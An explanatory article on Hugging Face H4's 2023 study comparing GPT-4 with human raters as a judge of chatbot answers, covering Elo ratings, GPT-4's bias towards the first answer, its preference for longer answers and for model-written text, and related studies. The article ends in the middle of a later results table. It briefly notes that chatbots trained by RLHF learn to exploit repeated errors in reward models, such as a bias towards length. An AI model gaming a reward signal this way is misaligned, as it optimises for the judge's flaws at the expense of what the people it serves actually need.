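# Hugging Face H4's Study of GPT-4 as a Judge of Chat Models

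## What H4 wanted to know and how it set up the test

Hugging Face, a company best known for its site for sharing AI models, published *Can foundation models label data like humans?* on its blog in June 2023. The study compares the older way of judging chatbots, in which people read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, with a newer way in which a language model picks instead. A model used like this is called an LLM-as-a-judge, or a model judge. The study used OpenAI's GPT-4 as the model judge, and Scale AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, supplied the human raters. GPT-4 and the human raters ranked four chatbots in the same order, but they often disagreed about individual answers, and GPT-4 had a strong tendency to pick whichever answer came first.

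The study came from Hugging Face's H4 team. *Zephyr* (Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues, 2023), which describes a chat model the team released in October 2023, spells out the name as "Helpful, Honest, Harmless, Huggy". Nazneen Rajani, the first author, had earlier led a research team at Salesforce. Nathan Lambert ran Hugging Face's work on training from human feedback, according to the podcast Latent Space, and later moved to the Allen Institute for AI. The other authors were Sheon Han, Jean Wang, Osvald Nitski, Edward Beeching and Lewis Tunstall.

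H4 had a practical reason to care about judges. In *Recipe for Training Helpful Chatbots*, a Stanford CS25 lecture from late 2023, Rajani said the team's goal was to take an openly available pre-trained model and reproduce on it the training that had turned OpenAI's models into assistants. OpenAI had outlined that training in its InstructGPT paper, and following the outline meant buying a great deal of human judgement.

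### Preference labels and their price

A preference label records which of two answers to the same prompt a rater prefers, and sometimes how strongly. Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can write down a formula for a good one. In his course lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert says that models, too, can often identify the better answer long before they can write it.

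Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that turns these labels into training. Developers first fine-tune a model on example conversations. They then collect labels on pairs of model answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will choose. The reward model gives each answer a score, r, and a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 links the scores to choices:

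P(rater prefers answer 1) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂)))

If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be preferred. As the gap widens, the probability that the higher-scoring answer is preferred approaches 1. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores. The reward model learns any bias in the labels, and the chatbot then learns it from the reward model.

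Good labels are expensive. Rajani told her Stanford audience that H4 had spent about half a million dollars on roughly 20,000 dialogues with preference ratings and 10,000 demonstrations that people wrote from scratch. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives a similar sum for a single contract at the smaller end of the market. He says the buyer and vendor have to agree on long, detailed instructions. The first weeks of a typical six-week delivery go largely to calibration, and the buyer can expect to throw out a larger share of those early batches. Labels also work best on answers from the model in training or a closely related model, so a team whose model has improved may need to buy new ones.

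Using a model as the judge eliminates the contract and most of the waiting. By spring 2023, developers of open models were already using model judges, though mainly to advertise their results.

### The claim behind "N% of the time"

A typical launch announcement that year said "our model is preferred to ChatGPT N% of the time". Hugging Face complained that such claims didn't mention that GPT-4 had judged the responses. Readers would naturally assume the percentage came from a survey of people. Lambert had raised the same objection shortly before in *Evaluating and uncovering open LLMs*, an essay in his newsletter, Interconnects. He expected GPT-4 to favour a certain style of response, probably the one that OpenAI's own feedback training had rewarded, and saw no reason why users should prefer it too.

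H4 wanted to know whether GPT-4's ratings track human ratings, and on which kinds of prompt. The team did not object in principle to using GPT-4 in place of human raters, and called it highly efficient for anyone who needs quick results.

The answer to that question can depend on what the ratings are for. Someone ranking chatbots only needs the totals to be right, so if GPT-4 misjudges a hundred pairs in one direction and a hundred in the other, the mistakes largely cancel. Errors do more harm when training a reward model, because the model learns from every label and the chatbot learns to exploit any repeated error, such as a preference for long answers. The study's title refers to labelling data for training, but the announcements the study criticised depended on ranking.

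Existing leaderboards could not answer the question. Hugging Face's own Open LLM Leaderboard used multiple-choice tests, which reveal little about how well a model converses. Chatbot Arena, a public site run by the research group LMSYS, asked visitors to vote between the answers of two anonymous models. The votes recorded real human preferences, but Lambert suspected that the visitors were mostly technical people asking technical questions, and the mix of prompts kept changing. In the same essay he proposed a fixed set of a few hundred held-out prompts, with human raters and control over the order in which they saw the answers. H4's study follows that plan closely and adds GPT-4 as a second judge.

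### Prompts, models and raters

The team gathered 327 prompts written by people. Some came from the evaluation set of Self-Instruct, an earlier research project on training models to follow instructions, and others came out of early discussions with data vendors. They covered text generation, brainstorming, question answering, summarisation, commonsense reasoning and coding. The median length was 15 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the longest prompt was 381. Only 25 prompts concerned code, so any finding about GPT-4 as a judge of programming is based on few examples.

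Four open chatbots answered every prompt: Koala 13B, Vicuna 13B, OpenAssistant 12B and Dolly 12B, where the number gives the size in billions of parameters. Vicuna was trained on conversations that users had held with ChatGPT, and Koala's training data included many such conversations. Volunteers had written the OpenAssistant data, and employees of the software company Databricks had written Dolly's. Comparing these models could therefore reveal any preference GPT-4 has for text that resembles its own.

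H4 used the same sampling settings for all four models. It also spent a lot of time finding the exact dialogue format each model expected, because a chatbot performs worse when its prompt doesn't match the format it was trained on. The team guessed that it still got only 70 to 90 per cent of what the models could do, so the ranking applies to these models under H4's settings. This limitation matters less for comparing the two judges, because both read the same answers.

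H4 compared all six pairings of the four models on every prompt, for a total of 1,962 comparisons. For each one, a rater gave a single number from 1 to 8. A 1 meant a strong preference for the first answer, an 8 meant a strong preference for the second, and 4 and 5 meant near ties that leaned toward the first and second, respectively. H4 took this scale from Anthropic's early work on preference models. The scale has no midpoint, so a rater who sees no difference still has to choose a side. To account for this, H4 calculated the results twice, once counting every 4 and 5 as a narrow win and once counting them as ties.

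Scale AI's raters were told to judge helpfulness and truthfulness, but Rajani's account of an earlier pilot gives reason to doubt that people could do this consistently. H4 had sent about 300 Self-Instruct prompts, with answers from its own models, to several data vendors. Rajani disagreed with most of the vendors' ratings and did not think they were high quality. The team's members then rated about 100 examples themselves, on a similar scale, and barely agreed with one another. Her explanation was that the models of early 2023 were so poor that raters were often choosing between two bad answers, and whether a pair got a 3 or a 7 was close to arbitrary. Of the vendors, Scale came closest to the team's own ratings.

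The pilot changes how one should read a disagreement between GPT-4 and a person, since a second person might also have disagreed with the first. The natural comparison is how often two of Scale's raters gave the same verdict on the same pair, but Hugging Face didn't publish that rate. The study therefore shows how much GPT-4 differed from the human ratings, but not how much those ratings differed from each other.

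### From comparisons to Elo ratings

To turn nearly two thousand verdicts into a ranking, H4 used Elo ratings, a system from competitive chess. Each player has a rating, R, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A leads B by 100 points, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25, and 10 to that power is about 0.56, so A should win 1/(1 + 0.56) of the time, or about 64 per cent. A lead of 200 points raises the figure to 76 per cent. The predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would not change them. This is also the Bradley–Terry formula from the reward model in different units, with about 174 Elo points to one unit of reward. The training method and the league table therefore make the same assumption about how people choose.

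In the standard procedure, every player starts with the same rating, which changes after each game. The winner takes points from the loser, and takes more if the win was unexpected. If the maximum change is 32 points, a common choice in chess, a favourite with a 100-point lead gains about 12 points by winning and drops about 20 by losing. A tie counts as half a win for each side.

Computing the ratings once gives a single number per model, with no measure of its uncertainty. The result also depends somewhat on the order of the games, because later results weigh more than earlier ones. Bootstrapping deals with both problems. The analyst draws a random sample of the recorded games, with some repeated and others left out, computes the ratings, and repeats the process many times. H4 did this 1,000 times and reported each model's median rating with a range around it. H4 pointed readers to a public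 LMSYS notebook for the mechanics, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) offers similar code for ratings and confidence intervals.

H4 gave the 5th and 95th percentiles for the human ratings but the 2.5th and 97.5th for GPT-4's, so GPT-4's ranges would look wider even if the two judges were equally consistent. Resampling also cannot detect bias. If a judge favours long answers in the original games, it favours them in all 1,000 samples, so the range may be narrow but surround the wrong rating.

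### The instructions to GPT-4

GPT-4 received each comparison as a block of text containing the question, the two answers labelled "Assistant 1" and "Assistant 2", and then the instructions. H4 adapted the wording from FastChat, LMSYS's software for running and evaluating chatbots. H4 asked GPT-4 to compare the answers for helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail. GPT-4 had to write a single number from 1 to 8 on the first line and a brief explanation below it, and was told not to let the order of the answers affect its judgement.

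Putting the rating before the explanation saved money, because H4 mostly discarded the explanations and could keep them short. It may also have made GPT-4 a worse judge. A language model writes one token at a time, so any reasoning it writes out can affect only the tokens that follow. An explanation written after the rating could justify it but not improve it. The team acknowledged this possible weakness, citing the prompt engineer Riley Goodside on how little a model can work out within a single token.

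A second difficulty, which the team did not discuss, is that the two judges had different instructions. Scale's raters were to look for helpfulness and truthfulness, whereas GPT-4's criteria included level of detail, which more or less encourages higher marks for longer answers. Some of the gap between GPT-4 and the human raters could therefore come from this difference in instructions. H4 did not test both judges with the same criteria, so its data cannot separate this effect from other causes of the gap.

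H4 also randomised which model's answer appeared first, to guard against position bias, a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. If Vicuna's answer had always come first, a judge biased towards first answers would have raised Vicuna's ranking. Random order spreads that advantage about equally across the models, so it doesn't distort the ranking, but the order can still affect individual verdicts.

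After GPT-4's first ratings looked uncertain, the team added a fifth set of answers to the same prompts, written by what it called highly trained humans. Scale's raters never compared these with the chatbots' answers, so only GPT-4's judgments of them exist. The human answers were short, with a mean length of 69 tokens and a median of 42, and a quarter of them had 18 tokens or fewer. Asked for the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, the human answered "Fiction", while Koala wrote a paragraph on romance, magical realism and the novel's plot.

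## What the experiment found

GPT-4 and Scale AI's raters ranked the four chatbots in the same order, and their ratings for any one model differed by at most 14 points. The table shows the median Elo ratings that Hugging Face published, calculated by treating every comparison as a win for one of the two models.

| Model | Human raters | 5th to 95th percentile | GPT-4 | 2.5th to 97.5th percentile |
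|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 1140 | 1061–1219 | 1134 | 1036–1222 |
| Koala 13B | 1073 | 999–1147 | 1082 | 989–1169 |
| OpenAssistant 12B | 986 | 913–1061 | 972 | 874–1062 |
| Dolly 12B | 802 | 730–878 | 812 | 723–909 |

Vicuna's 338-point lead over Dolly in the human ratings implies that the raters would prefer Vicuna's answer about 88 per cent of the time. GPT-4's ratings imply 86 per cent. Vicuna's lead over Koala is much smaller, implying a win rate of about 60 per cent with the human raters and 57 per cent with GPT-4. The human raters scored Vicuna and Koala as a near tie (a 4 or a 5) in 96 of 327 comparisons, more than for any other pair. Counting near ties as ties did not change either judge's ranking, but it cut Vicuna's lead over Koala in GPT-4's ratings from 52 points to 32.

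Vicuna's and Koala's ranges overlap heavily for both judges. If the bootstrap results roughly follow a bell curve, both sets of percentiles imply a standard deviation of 45 to 48 points, so the ranges don't suggest that GPT-4 was less consistent.

The ranges probably also overstate the doubt about the ranking. In Hugging Face's *Add GPT-4 & human eval tab*, the code behind the study's public leaderboard, a single game can move a rating by up to 32 points, so the last few dozen games in each shuffled sample have an outsized effect. LMSYS replaced this method in Chatbot Arena with the Bradley–Terry model in December 2023, which it said made the ratings significantly more stable. A simple win rate is also steadier. If the human raters preferred Vicuna to Koala in 60 per cent of 327 comparisons, the margin of error would be about five percentage points.

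GPT-4 ranked the four models in the same order as the human raters did, but this is only modest evidence that it can replace them. Dolly was so far behind that almost any sensible judge would have put it last, and a judge who ordered the other three at random would match the human ranking one time in six. The closeness of GPT-4's ratings to the human ratings is more impressive.

### GPT-4's bias towards the first answer

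GPT-4's individual ratings clustered at 1, the strongest possible preference for the first answer. Because the order of the answers was randomised, a judge who looked only at the content would have given roughly as many 8s as 1s.

A made-up example shows why the ranking can stay the same despite this bias. Suppose Vicuna has the better answer in 80 per cent of its comparisons with a rival, but in 30 per cent of all comparisons the judge picks whichever answer comes first, regardless of content. Vicuna comes first in half of those, so its win rate is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 71 per cent. Vicuna still wins overall, though its Elo lead shrinks from about 241 points to 156. The bias affects the individual labels more, because it makes the judge pick the worse answer in 15 per cent of all comparisons.

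In reward model training, those wrong labels are mostly noise. A reward model scores each answer separately, without information about which came first, so it cannot learn to favour the first position. But the noise means it needs more labels to learn the same amount.

Oddly, H4's results show little of the shrinkage in this example. GPT-4's ratings separated Vicuna and Dolly by 322 points, almost as many as the human ratings did. Perhaps the bias mostly made GPT-4's preferences more extreme, turning a 3 into a 1, and seldom changed the winner. Or perhaps GPT-4 had stronger preferences than the human raters when the content of the answers decided its choice. Showing GPT-4 every pair in both orders would have helped to settle this, but H4 randomized the order instead.

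Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, did show GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, using similar answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65 per cent of the pairs, favoured whichever answer came first on 30 per cent, and favoured the second on 5 per cent. The test was hard because even a person would sometimes struggle to tell the answers apart. On H4's scale, 1 means "the first answer is much better", so a score of 1 could reflect a bias towards the first answer or towards the number itself. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the better answer or declare a tie, and the bias remained, so a tendency to write the number 1 can't fully explain it.

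The size of the bias depends on the task and the judge. *AI-AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4 chose the first of two products 75 per cent of the time, but the first of two paper abstracts only 56 per cent of the time. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17, which could easily happen by chance.

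### Two attempts to remove the bias

H4 tried two changes to the prompt. The next table compares the resulting ratings with GPT-4's original ones, and this time includes the answers by trained human writers.

| Source of the answers | Original prompt | Warning about bias | Separate scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 1148 | 1066 | 1136 |
| Koala | 1097 | 1105 | 1081 |
| OpenAssistant | 985 | 1075 | 961 |
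| Human writers | 940 | 916 | 958 |
| Dolly | 824 | 835 | 862 |

In a single sentence, H4 warned GPT-4 that models like it are extremely prone to position bias and tend to return 1, and asked it to try to correct for this. GPT-4 then favoured the second answer instead, though less strongly, and sometimes returned a 0, which isn't on the scale. Koala now ranked first, and Vicuna went from 163 points ahead of OpenAssistant to 9 points behind it. When H4 counted 4s and 5s as ties, Vicuna returned to first place with 1110 points, ahead of Koala with 1085 and OpenAssistant with 1075.

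This result is worrying for anyone who reports a ranking from a model judge. The order was random, so reversing the position bias should not have helped or hurt any particular chatbot. The warning probably changed how GPT-4 weighed the answers themselves, and the winner then depended on how H4 treated near ties.

The other change worked better. GPT-4 still read both answers together, but scored each one separately instead of giving the pair a single number from 1 to 8. This substantially reduced the position bias and kept the original order of the models. Hugging Face mixes up the words "score" and "ranking" when describing this change.

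H4 still preferred the 1-to-8 scale because it resembles the way developers collect preference labels for RLHF. The team said that scores alone had not produced reliable reward models, but comparisons had. This objection to scoring is reasonable if the aim is to train a reward model directly on the scores. It matters less for a leaderboard, since the winner is still the model with the higher score.

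A more direct fix is to ask the judge twice, with the order of the answers swapped, and count a win only if the same answer wins both times. Zheng and colleagues used this rule in their later experiments.

### How well the individual ratings matched

H4 compared the judges answer by answer by calculating the correlation between GPT-4's ratings and the human ones, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The correlation was highest for brainstorming, at 0.60, and creative generation, at 0.55. It was 0.46 for commonsense reasoning, 0.44 for question answering, 0.40 for summarisation and 0.33 for code. H4 put the overall correlation for non-coding tasks at about 0.5, which means one judge's ratings account for only about a quarter of the variation in the other's.

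H4 attributed the disagreements to people being better than GPT-4 at spotting a model's factual errors. If so, the judges should disagree most on tasks where an answer can be plainly wrong, and least on brainstorming, where it rarely is. This is plausible, but H4 did not report checking whether the disagreements clustered on answers with factual errors.

The figure for code is also rough. The 25 coding prompts gave at most 150 comparisons, and even if those were all independent, the true correlation could easily be between 0.18 and 0.47. That range includes the figures for summarisation, question answering and commonsense reasoning. The difference between code and brainstorming is more likely to be real.

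Position bias probably lowered all six correlations. If a human rater gives a pair a 4 and GPT-4 gives it a 1 because of the order, they have picked the same winner but their ratings are far apart. Averaging GPT-4's ratings over both orders might well have brought them closer to the human ratings.

The biggest problem is that H4 didn't report how well Scale's raters agreed with one another. GPT-4's correlation of 0.5 is nearly as good as a second person's if two raters would correlate at only 0.55, but GPT-4 is a poor substitute if they would correlate at 0.9. H4 may have had the data to calculate this figure, because its leaderboard code loads a list of individual ratings alongside the consolidated human rating for each pair. In a study published the same month, Zheng and colleagues did report how often people agreed with one another.

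### GPT-4's low opinion of human writers

GPT-4 gave the human-written answers an Elo rating of 940, below three of the four chatbots. That rating implies that GPT-4 would prefer Vicuna's answer to the trained writer's about 77 per cent of the time. H4 called the result "blatantly confusing".

In one example, GPT-4 preferred an answer with a factual error. Asked about the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*, the human writer answered "Fiction", while Koala wrote a paragraph describing two men, Fermina Daza and Florentino Ariza, who are both in love with "her", even though Fermina Daza is the woman in the story. GPT-4 gave the comparison a 1, the strongest preference for Koala, and praised Koala's answer as more detailed and accurate.

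GPT-4 clearly missed an error here, but it's hard to tell why it chose Koala. Koala's answer came first, was much longer, and read like a chatbot's. H4 had also told GPT-4 in the prompt to consider the level of detail. Some people might have picked Koala's answer too, despite the mistake, because "Fiction" is correct but not very informative.

In another of H4's examples, GPT-4's score did not match its explanation. The task was to say whether a document about scattered sunlight was relevant to the search "why sky is blue". The human wrote "relevant", while Dolly rambled about the advantages and disadvantages of its own answer. GPT-4 gave a 5, which on H4's scale slightly favours the second answer, here the human's. But its explanation leaned towards Dolly's, and H4's caption also recorded a narrow win for Dolly. Someone training on this label would not know which answer GPT-4 preferred.

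H4 suspected that GPT-4 favors the style of models trained on the outputs of other language models, especially OpenAI's. The team used the term "unintentional doping" for training a chatbot on ChatGPT's answers and then having a closely related model judge it. H4 also thought GPT-4 was heavily biased against short, correct answers, which later benchmarks tried to correct for. Most of the human answers were short, so this bias could explain much of their low rating even if GPT-4 had no preference for OpenAI's style.

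The ratings of the four chatbots allow a rough check of whether GPT-4 favours models that sound like ChatGPT. On average, GPT-4 rated Vicuna and Koala, the two trained on ChatGPT conversations, 216 points higher than OpenAssistant and Dolly. The human raters' gap was 213 points. Favouritism should have made GPT-4's gap clearly larger than the human one, so this comparison gives no sign of it, though position bias may have hidden some.

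That leaves the human-written answers as H4's main evidence, but no human rater compared them with the chatbots' answers. Scale's raters might also have preferred Vicuna, so calling GPT-4's judgement a mistake requires evidence that people would have judged differently.

Laurito and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on other material. GPT-4 chose product descriptions written by GPT-4 over human-written ones 88 per cent of the time, while the human judges, a small group of research assistants, chose them only 28 per cent of the time. For paper abstracts of roughly equal length, the figures were 77 per cent for GPT-4 and 60 per cent for people. GPT-4 chose model-written text more often than people did in both cases, but people also favoured it for abstracts, so H4's raters could have favoured either model-written or human-written text.

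A general preference for model-written text is also different from a preference for OpenAI's text in particular. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) reanalysed a larger version of the same experiment, in which five models both wrote the descriptions and chose between them. Models favoured their own text by an extra 1.9 percentage points, which is too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed no sign of favouring each other's text either.

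The evidence is stronger for the effect of training, which was H4's concern. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same small model on answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, then had those three models judge the results. GPT-4o and Gemini each favoured the model trained on its own answers, giving it a win rate about 24 to 28 per cent above that model's average across the two judges. The effect was close to zero when GPT-4o was paired with Llama. The "doping" H4 described therefore happens only with some combinations of models, and H4's experiment could not show whether it happened with GPT-4 and Vicuna.

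### How far the results reach

H4 tested four fairly weak chatbots with one model as judge and one main prompt. Two pairs of close competitors would have made a harder test than a group with Dolly in last place. The experiment with the warning also shows that a different prompt might have produced a different ranking. H4 invited suggestions for more chatbots in a Hugging Face discussion thread, *Models for Human/GPT4 Eval*, and said it could test many more with GPT-4 than with people, but "without human it's hard to calibrate".

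Some of H4's conclusions go further than its data. The team wrote that GPT-4 prefers models trained on OpenAI's outputs over "more factual and useful content", and gave Vicuna and Alpaca as examples. The study didn't measure whether the human answers were more factual or useful. Alpaca, a Stanford model trained on answers from an OpenAI model, was not in the experiment. sheonhan's *Update Vicuna link* edits leaderboard code that has links for only Koala, Vicuna, OpenAssistant and Dolly.

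## How other studies compared model judges with people

On 9 June 2023, Zheng and colleagues, the LMSYS researchers behind Chatbot Arena, posted a comparison of GPT-4 with human raters. They found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. They were much more enthusiastic than H4 and suggested that model judges could become a standard part of future benchmarks.

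### The LMSYS study

The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 two-part questions, ten in each of eight categories, including writing, maths and coding. In one, the chatbot has to write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna 13B, Alpaca 13B and LLaMA 13B, a base model not trained as a chatbot. GPT-4 compared every pair of answers, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on a sample of them. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 3,000 pairs of answers that visitors to Chatbot Arena had already voted on.

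MT-Bench's set-up suited GPT-4 better than H4's did. The people judging MT-Bench answers had almost the same instructions as GPT-4, so both applied the same criteria. GPT-4 also explained its reasoning before giving a verdict and judged each pair of answers in both orders.

The next table shows how often two judges gave the same verdict on the first part of each question.

| Judges compared | Ties counted | Ties left out |
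|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and one person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and the majority of people | 67% | 85% |
| One person and the majority of people | 81% | 90% |
| Two judges guessing at random | 33% | 50% |

The results for the second part were similar, except that two people agreed slightly more often, at 67 per cent with ties counted.

The 85 per cent figure excludes ties, and the researchers recorded a tie whenever GPT-4 changed its verdict after the answers swapped places. The figure therefore covers only 859 of 1,343 comparisons and omits every case where the order decided GPT-4's verdict. The Chatbot Arena results show how much excluding ties can raise agreement. GPT-3.5's agreement with visitors was 83 per cent without ties but 54 per cent with them, while GPT-4's was 87 per cent without ties and 64 per cent with them. The lower figures are more relevant to anyone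 who needs a label for every pair.

GPT-4 could have gained its small lead over people just by picking the popular answer more consistently. Suppose that, on every question, 89 per cent of people prefer the same answer. Two random people will then agree about 80 per cent of the time (0.89² + 0.11²), but a judge who always picks the popular answer will agree with a random person 89 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues recognised this problem and added a comparison with the majority, where a single person did better than GPT-4. That comparison favours people, because each person's own vote helps to decide the majority. GPT-4 was probably about as good as one more human rater at predicting how people would vote.

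When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them GPT-4's explanation. Voters found it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases, and in 34 per cent they were willing to change their vote. The explanations may have contained something the voters had missed, or they may just have been persuasive. Showing some voters an equally fluent argument for the other answer would have helped distinguish these possibilities.

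### How 85 per cent agreement fits with a correlation of 0.5

H4's correlation of about 0.5 sounds much worse than 85 per cent agreement, but the two numbers are on different scales. Imagine two judges who each pick the first answer half the time and never declare a tie. Record each verdict as +1 for the first answer and −1 for the second. The correlation is then the average product of their verdicts, which is +1 when they agree and −1 when they disagree. If they agree with probability p, then:

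correlation = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Agreement of 85 per cent therefore corresponds to a correlation of 0.70, and 75 per cent to 0.50. Guessing gives 50 per cent agreement but a correlation of 0.

With ties counted, a similar adjustment is Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

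With a chance level of 33 per cent, 66 per cent agreement between GPT-4 and one person gives a kappa of about 0.49, and 63 per cent agreement between two people gives a kappa of about 0.45.

These sums are only an illustration, because H4 correlated ratings from 1 to 8, which also reflect how strong each preference was, and the two studies used different models, prompts and raters. But the sums show that the results don't contradict each other, and they suggest an answer to the question H4 left open. If Scale's raters agreed with one another about as often as the LMSYS voters did, GPT-4's correlation of 0.5 may have been close to what a second person would have achieved.

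The adjustment for chance matters even more when one verdict is very common. In an example from *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026), a model judged whether each of 105 responses gave a faithful description. It called every response faithful, which matched the human labels on 102 of them but missed all three inaccurate ones. Its raw agreement was 97 per cent, but its kappa works out at zero.

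### Ranking models and judging single answers

The agreement rate also depends on which models are being compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70 per cent of verdicts when two models were closely matched, and on nearly 100 per cent when one was far better. Their six models ranged from LLaMA to GPT-4, so many of the comparisons were easy.

As in H4's study, GPT-4 matched people more closely in its totals than in its individual verdicts. Its win rates for the six models closely followed those from human votes. But a judge that is right 70 per cent of the time needs many more prompts than people do to separate two similar models. Suppose people prefer model A's answer on 60 per cent of prompts, and GPT-4 gets 30 per cent of verdicts wrong at random. GPT-4 will then prefer A on 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54 per cent, of prompts. About 100 human verdicts are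 enough to bring the margin of error down to A's ten-point lead over an even split, but GPT-4 needs about 600 to do the same for its four-point lead, which is more than MT-Bench's 80 questions or H4's 327 prompts would provide.

### Position bias and judging in both orders

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) also found a strong position bias, as H4 did. ChatGPT compared its own answers to 80 questions with Vicuna's. Vicuna won on 2 questions when its answer came first and on 66 when it came second. Choosing the order could therefore make either model look far better.

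GPT-4 had a weaker bias in the opposite direction, towards the first answer. Moving Vicuna's answers from first to second place cut its win rate against ChatGPT from 51 per cent to 24 per cent, and swapping the order changed GPT-4's verdict on 37 of the 80 questions. When Vicuna's opponent was Alpaca, a much weaker model, only 4 verdicts changed. Zheng and colleagues similarly found that GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts on 68 per cent of pairs from GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, but on 99 per cent of pairs from GPT-3.5 and the weaker LLaMA. Position matters most when the answers are close in quality, and developers most need a reliable judge for those comparisons.

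The LMSYS judges' consistency on near-identical answers also varied by subject. They were consistent on 86 per cent of maths and coding questions but only 36 per cent of humanities questions. In H4's study, GPT-4 matched people best on creative tasks and worst on code. Both results can hold because a judge can be consistently wrong. In 20 trials on maths questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer 14 times, sometimes on problems it could solve. When the researchers had GPT-4 solve the problem separately and then included its solution in the prompt, the failures fell to 3.

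The two teams got different results when they asked for scores. H4 found that asking GPT-4 to score each answer separately made the position bias much smaller. In the LMSYS test on near-identical answers, asking for two scores instead of a verdict made the bias worse. GPT-4's consistency fell from 65 per cent to 51 per cent, and it favoured the first answer 46 per cent of the time instead of 30 per cent.

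The results most likely differ because the teams started from different prompts. Hugging Face had asked for a single number from 1 to 8 before any explanation, and GPT-4 wrote 1 far too often, so almost any other format might have helped. LMSYS had already asked for an explanation first and allowed a tie. Switching to scores may have made ties rarer, since even a small difference between two scores produces a winner. Chance may also have contributed, because the drop in consistency amounts to only 11 of 80 questions. Wang and colleagues also asked for two scores and still got conflicting verdicts on nearly half of the close comparisons, so scoring does not reliably make verdicts consistent.

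Judging each pair in both orders is more reliable, and there are two common ways to combine the results. Suppose GPT-4 gives Vicuna 9 and ChatGPT 7 when Vicuna comes first, then gives ChatGPT 8 and Vicuna 7 after the swap. Under Zheng and colleagues' rule, this is a tie. Wang and colleagues would average the scores and give Vicuna a narrow win, by 8 to 7.5. The first method is more cautious but leaves fewer labels to train on. Both methods double the number of calls to the judge.

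Swapping the order makes the comparison fair but doesn't necessarily make the judge much more accurate. Three members of Wang's team labelled the 80 pairs of answers from Vicuna and ChatGPT by hand. GPT-4 matched their majority verdict 53 per cent of the time when it gave scores before explaining them, and 57 per cent when it explained first. This modest gain supports H4's suspicion that putting the rating first held GPT-4 back. Averaging six judgements in a single order raised the figure to 61 per cent, and splitting the six between both orders raised it to 63, so most of the improvement came from averaging more judgements. The three labellers matched the majority 72 per cent of the time, although their own votes helped decide it.

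Later benchmarks also had the judge compare each pair of answers in both orders. Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark with a model judge, does this to avoid position bias, according to *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024). Swapping the order can't remove a preference for long or confident answers, because that preference is the same in both orders.

### People as a yardstick

All these studies treat human votes as the standard, but people can be wrong about which answer is better. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers and asked about 70 crowd workers to compare the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. The workers rated roughly 70 per cent of the best imitation model's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

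The imitation models mostly learned ChatGPT's style, using lists where it did and adopting its authoritative tone, but they did not gain its knowledge. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, the score of a model with 13 billion parameters fell from 20 to 15 after this training, while ChatGPT scored 31. In one example, the imitation model compared two reinforcement learning methods in a well-organised list that was entirely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that raters who lacked expertise or time could easily miss such errors.

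GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings. High agreement between GPT-4 and people may therefore mean that the same style misleads both. The study does not show how often this happened, because the factual test used different questions from the ones the workers saw.

This complicates H4's results. GPT-4 scored the two chatbots trained on ChatGPT conversations no higher than the human raters did, but that comparison would not show whether both overrated ChatGPT's style. The LMSYS study had some protection against this problem because its voters were mostly graduate students and could see a reference solution for some of the maths and reasoning questions.

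### What newer judges can do

Later studies tested more models on a wider range of tasks. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) gave 11 models the instructions that people had followed in 20 existing datasets, together named JUDGE-BENCH. GPT-4o had an average kappa of 0.28 on tasks with categories and an average correlation of 0.50 on tasks with graded ratings. Its agreement with people varied widely between tasks. The correlation was 0.78 for the quality of generated recipes, but kappa was negative, or worse than guessing, on some judgements about the safety of conversations.

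The models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts on graded tasks. Bavaresco and colleagues suggested that non-experts may rely more on surface features, as models do, though they called this speculative. This explanation would fit what Gudibande and colleagues found.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) is the closest update to the LMSYS study on comparing chatbot answers. It tested 21 model judges on the MT-Bench votes and on JudgeBench, a benchmark in which one answer is objectively correct. The next table shows how often four of the judges matched the labels, excluding ties.

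| Judge | MT-Bench votes | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 96% |

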